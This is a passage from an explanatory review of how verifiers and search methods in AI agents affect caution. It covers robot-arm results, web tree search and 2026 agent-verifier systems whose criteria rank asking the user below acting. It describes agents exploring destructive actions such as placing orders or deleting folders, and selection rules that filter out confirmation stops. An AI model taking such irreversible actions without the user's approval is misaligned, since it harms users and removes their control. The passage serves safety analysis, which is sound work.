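| Verifier error | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations | New weights: safe completion | New weights: violations |
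|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

The starting values for the new weights differ partly because the two arm comparisons leave out the three cases used for fitting.

Soft selection helped with all three errors, though the best setting differed for each, and selection that was too soft lost most of the benefit. Khattar and colleagues tried four settings on the same cases used for the results, so the gains in the table are probably somewhat too high.

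On the hardest human-interaction tasks, with the arm simulated as too strong, extra candidates had raised violations to 18%. With the new weights and 75 candidates, violations were 4% and safe completion was 86%. Results across all the cases were mixed, and both measures got worse with the weak arm.

The fitted weights help explain why recalibration does not reliably protect caution. For the verifier with wrong object positions, the best-fitting safety weight was zero, so predicted violations no longer counted against a movement. This may be reasonable if the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful, but it left no reason to choose the slower route. The weights were also fitted to maximise the true score with its original equal weights, so fitting could correct for the verifier's errors but not for a poorly chosen violation penalty in the true score itself.

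### Searching a website by trying things out

Unlike the robot, which could simulate a movement before making it, a web agent often can't predict what a button does without clicking it. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a search that finds out by trying actions on the website. From each page, the agent tries up to five actions, then continues from the most promising page, examining up to 20 pages before it commits to a path. To go back, it resets the website and repeats the earlier steps. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on websites modelled on real ones, the search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

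Resetting works on a test site, but a real shop will still have the order. Koh and colleagues therefore warn that an agent in real use must not explore destructive actions, which they define as those that change a site irreversibly and are difficult to backtrack from. They suggest several safeguards:

- a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and blocks them
- hand-written rules that put certain pages off limits
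- a model that simulates the website, so that the agent can search without touching the real one
- a restriction built into the value function, the scorer that guides the search.

The restriction has to block the action itself, because a lower score from the value function wouldn't prevent it. In the published algorithm, the search scores a page and then tries the proposed actions from it, and the score only affects which result it examines next. If a checkout page scored 0, the agent could still click the order button while exploring.

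The value function also gives little credit for stopping. It rates a page 1 if the task is done, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the way there, and 0 otherwise, then averages 20 such ratings. An agent waiting for permission to pay has not finished, so it should get 0.5 at most. In any case, the agents in these experiments could click, type, scroll and end the task with an answer, but they had no action for asking the user a question.

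Choosing among completed runs is even riskier, because each run has to finish before the system can score it. If a shopping agent used best-of-5 this way on a live account, the user could end up with five orders, even though the system selects only one run.

Some later systems compare possible actions before taking one. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) samples up to eight commands at each step of a computer task, has a verifier compare them and runs only the winner. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier, this raised a small model's success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 50.0% to 68.0%. Rejected commands can't do any damage, and the result depends on whether the verifier can predict what a command would do.

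Other verifiers investigate after a run has finished. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can open files and operate the computer to check whether an agent did its job. When it checks the same run several times, its instructions forbid changes such as creating files or buying things. Cui and colleagues also recommend running it in a restricted environment, because it could delete files by accident.

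### What agent verifiers give credit for

Verifiers like these determine which action or run is selected, so their criteria affect whether cautious actions are chosen. The criteria in four systems from 2026 reward finishing the task, and none mentions asking for confirmation or declining. The papers test whether selection produces more successful runs. They don't measure how often a request for confirmation is selected, so the likely outcome has to be inferred from the criteria and the selection rules.

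Kang and colleagues publish their full instructions. One version has the verifier rate each command from 0 to 10. Destructive commands get 0, and commands that probably leave the computer unchanged get 1 or 2. Repeated waiting can't score above 3 unless something new makes it necessary, and uncertainty lowers the score. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds a large folder that it didn't create. A literal reading of the scale gives roughly these scores:

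| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Delete the folder, if the verifier considers this destructive | 0 |
| Delete the folder, if the verifier considers this progress | 7–8 |
| List the folder's contents first | 3–5 |
| Ask the user whether they need it | 1–2 |

The verifier scores asking above a deletion that it correctly classifies as destructive, but below one that it misclassifies as progress. It also scores asking below listing the contents, which is itself a cautious step, so the instructions don't penalise all caution. Under these instructions, checks that settle a specific question score higher than checks that only produce more information.

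Three other features of the system could work against conservative actions. The verifier receives the task, the earlier commands and the candidates, but not the reasoning behind each candidate. If the agent chose to wait because the folder might belong to someone else, the verifier's input wouldn't include that reason. In the version that compares commands in pairs, the system also drops candidates that aren't valid tool calls, so a question written as ordinary text would probably never reach the verifier. It also merges identical commands, so if seven of the eight candidates were the same careful check, that check would compete with the eighth on equal terms.

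Kang and colleagues trained a small verifier to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, then had another model review the cases where the two disagreed. Of the small verifier's 1,810 clear mistakes, 67% concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. Such mistakes could cause a verifier to miss an unsafe choice, although most of them probably involved nothing destructive.

These criteria make sense for a benchmark, where tasks run in disposable environments and automatic tests decide whether they succeeded. Asking a question there would presumably only waste time. The risk comes when a developer uses the same instructions on a real computer, where someone could answer and the files matter.

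Kwok and colleagues instead score completed runs. For coding agents, they use three criteria: whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. A run that ended with a question would probably do badly on the first two.

One of their examples shows that the same criteria can favour a careful agent. In two runs, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs directly. In the other, it gave up waiting and tested against a modified copy of the database. The verifier scored the careful run higher in 77 of 100 evaluations, while an ordinary judge grading from 1 to 5 gave the two runs the same score in 88 of 100. Waiting helped here because it led to a correct result, which the criteria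 reward. Asking permission may not change the result, in which case the criteria would not favour it.

The verifier built by Cui and colleagues decides whether a run succeeded by checking whether the agent fully achieved the objective, whether there were errors or incomplete steps, and whether the computer ended up in the expected state. If the request was to buy a book, the verifier can check the order page for the book. The book would not be there if the agent had stopped at the checkout to confirm the price.

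The selection rule picks the successful run with the highest confidence and chooses at random only if every run failed. Suppose an agent stops to confirm in 40% of its runs and buys the book in the other 60%, and the verifier labels every purchase a success and every stop a failure. With four runs, the system returns a stop only if all four runs stopped. This happens 2.6% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run, so the survival ratio is about 0.06. If the user had already approved the price, losing those stops would be an improvement.

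*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to crediting caution separately. Its verifier turns the task description into a list of requirements, uninfluenced by the agent's own account of its work, and tests each one. If the task said to ask before deleting anything, the list could include that requirement, and a run that deleted files without asking could fail it. The verifier would have no clear basis for adding the requirement if the task didn't mention asking.

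The verifier is cautious about its own conclusions, reporting when it can't check a requirement and not counting that requirement as met. On 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, it picked a successful run 30 times, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' scoring method using the same model.

But Sun and colleagues also use the verifier while an agent is still working, and there it discourages stopping. In their maths and command-line tests, an agent that tries to stop without the verifier's certificate has to continue, up to three times for each final claim. This raised the number of command-line tasks completed from 63 to 73 out of 87, but it could also pressure an agent to continue when it had a good reason to stop. The experiment can't show how the verifier affects refusals, because Sun and colleagues reran any attempt in which the model refused the task.

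A developer could measure these effects directly by recording all the candidates at each step and labelling which actions were conservative and which of those were warranted. Kang and colleagues already collected more than 117,000 pairwise comparisons of commands to train their verifier. A similar dataset with labels for caution would show how often a verifier ranks asking or waiting below acting, and how often that ranking is correct.
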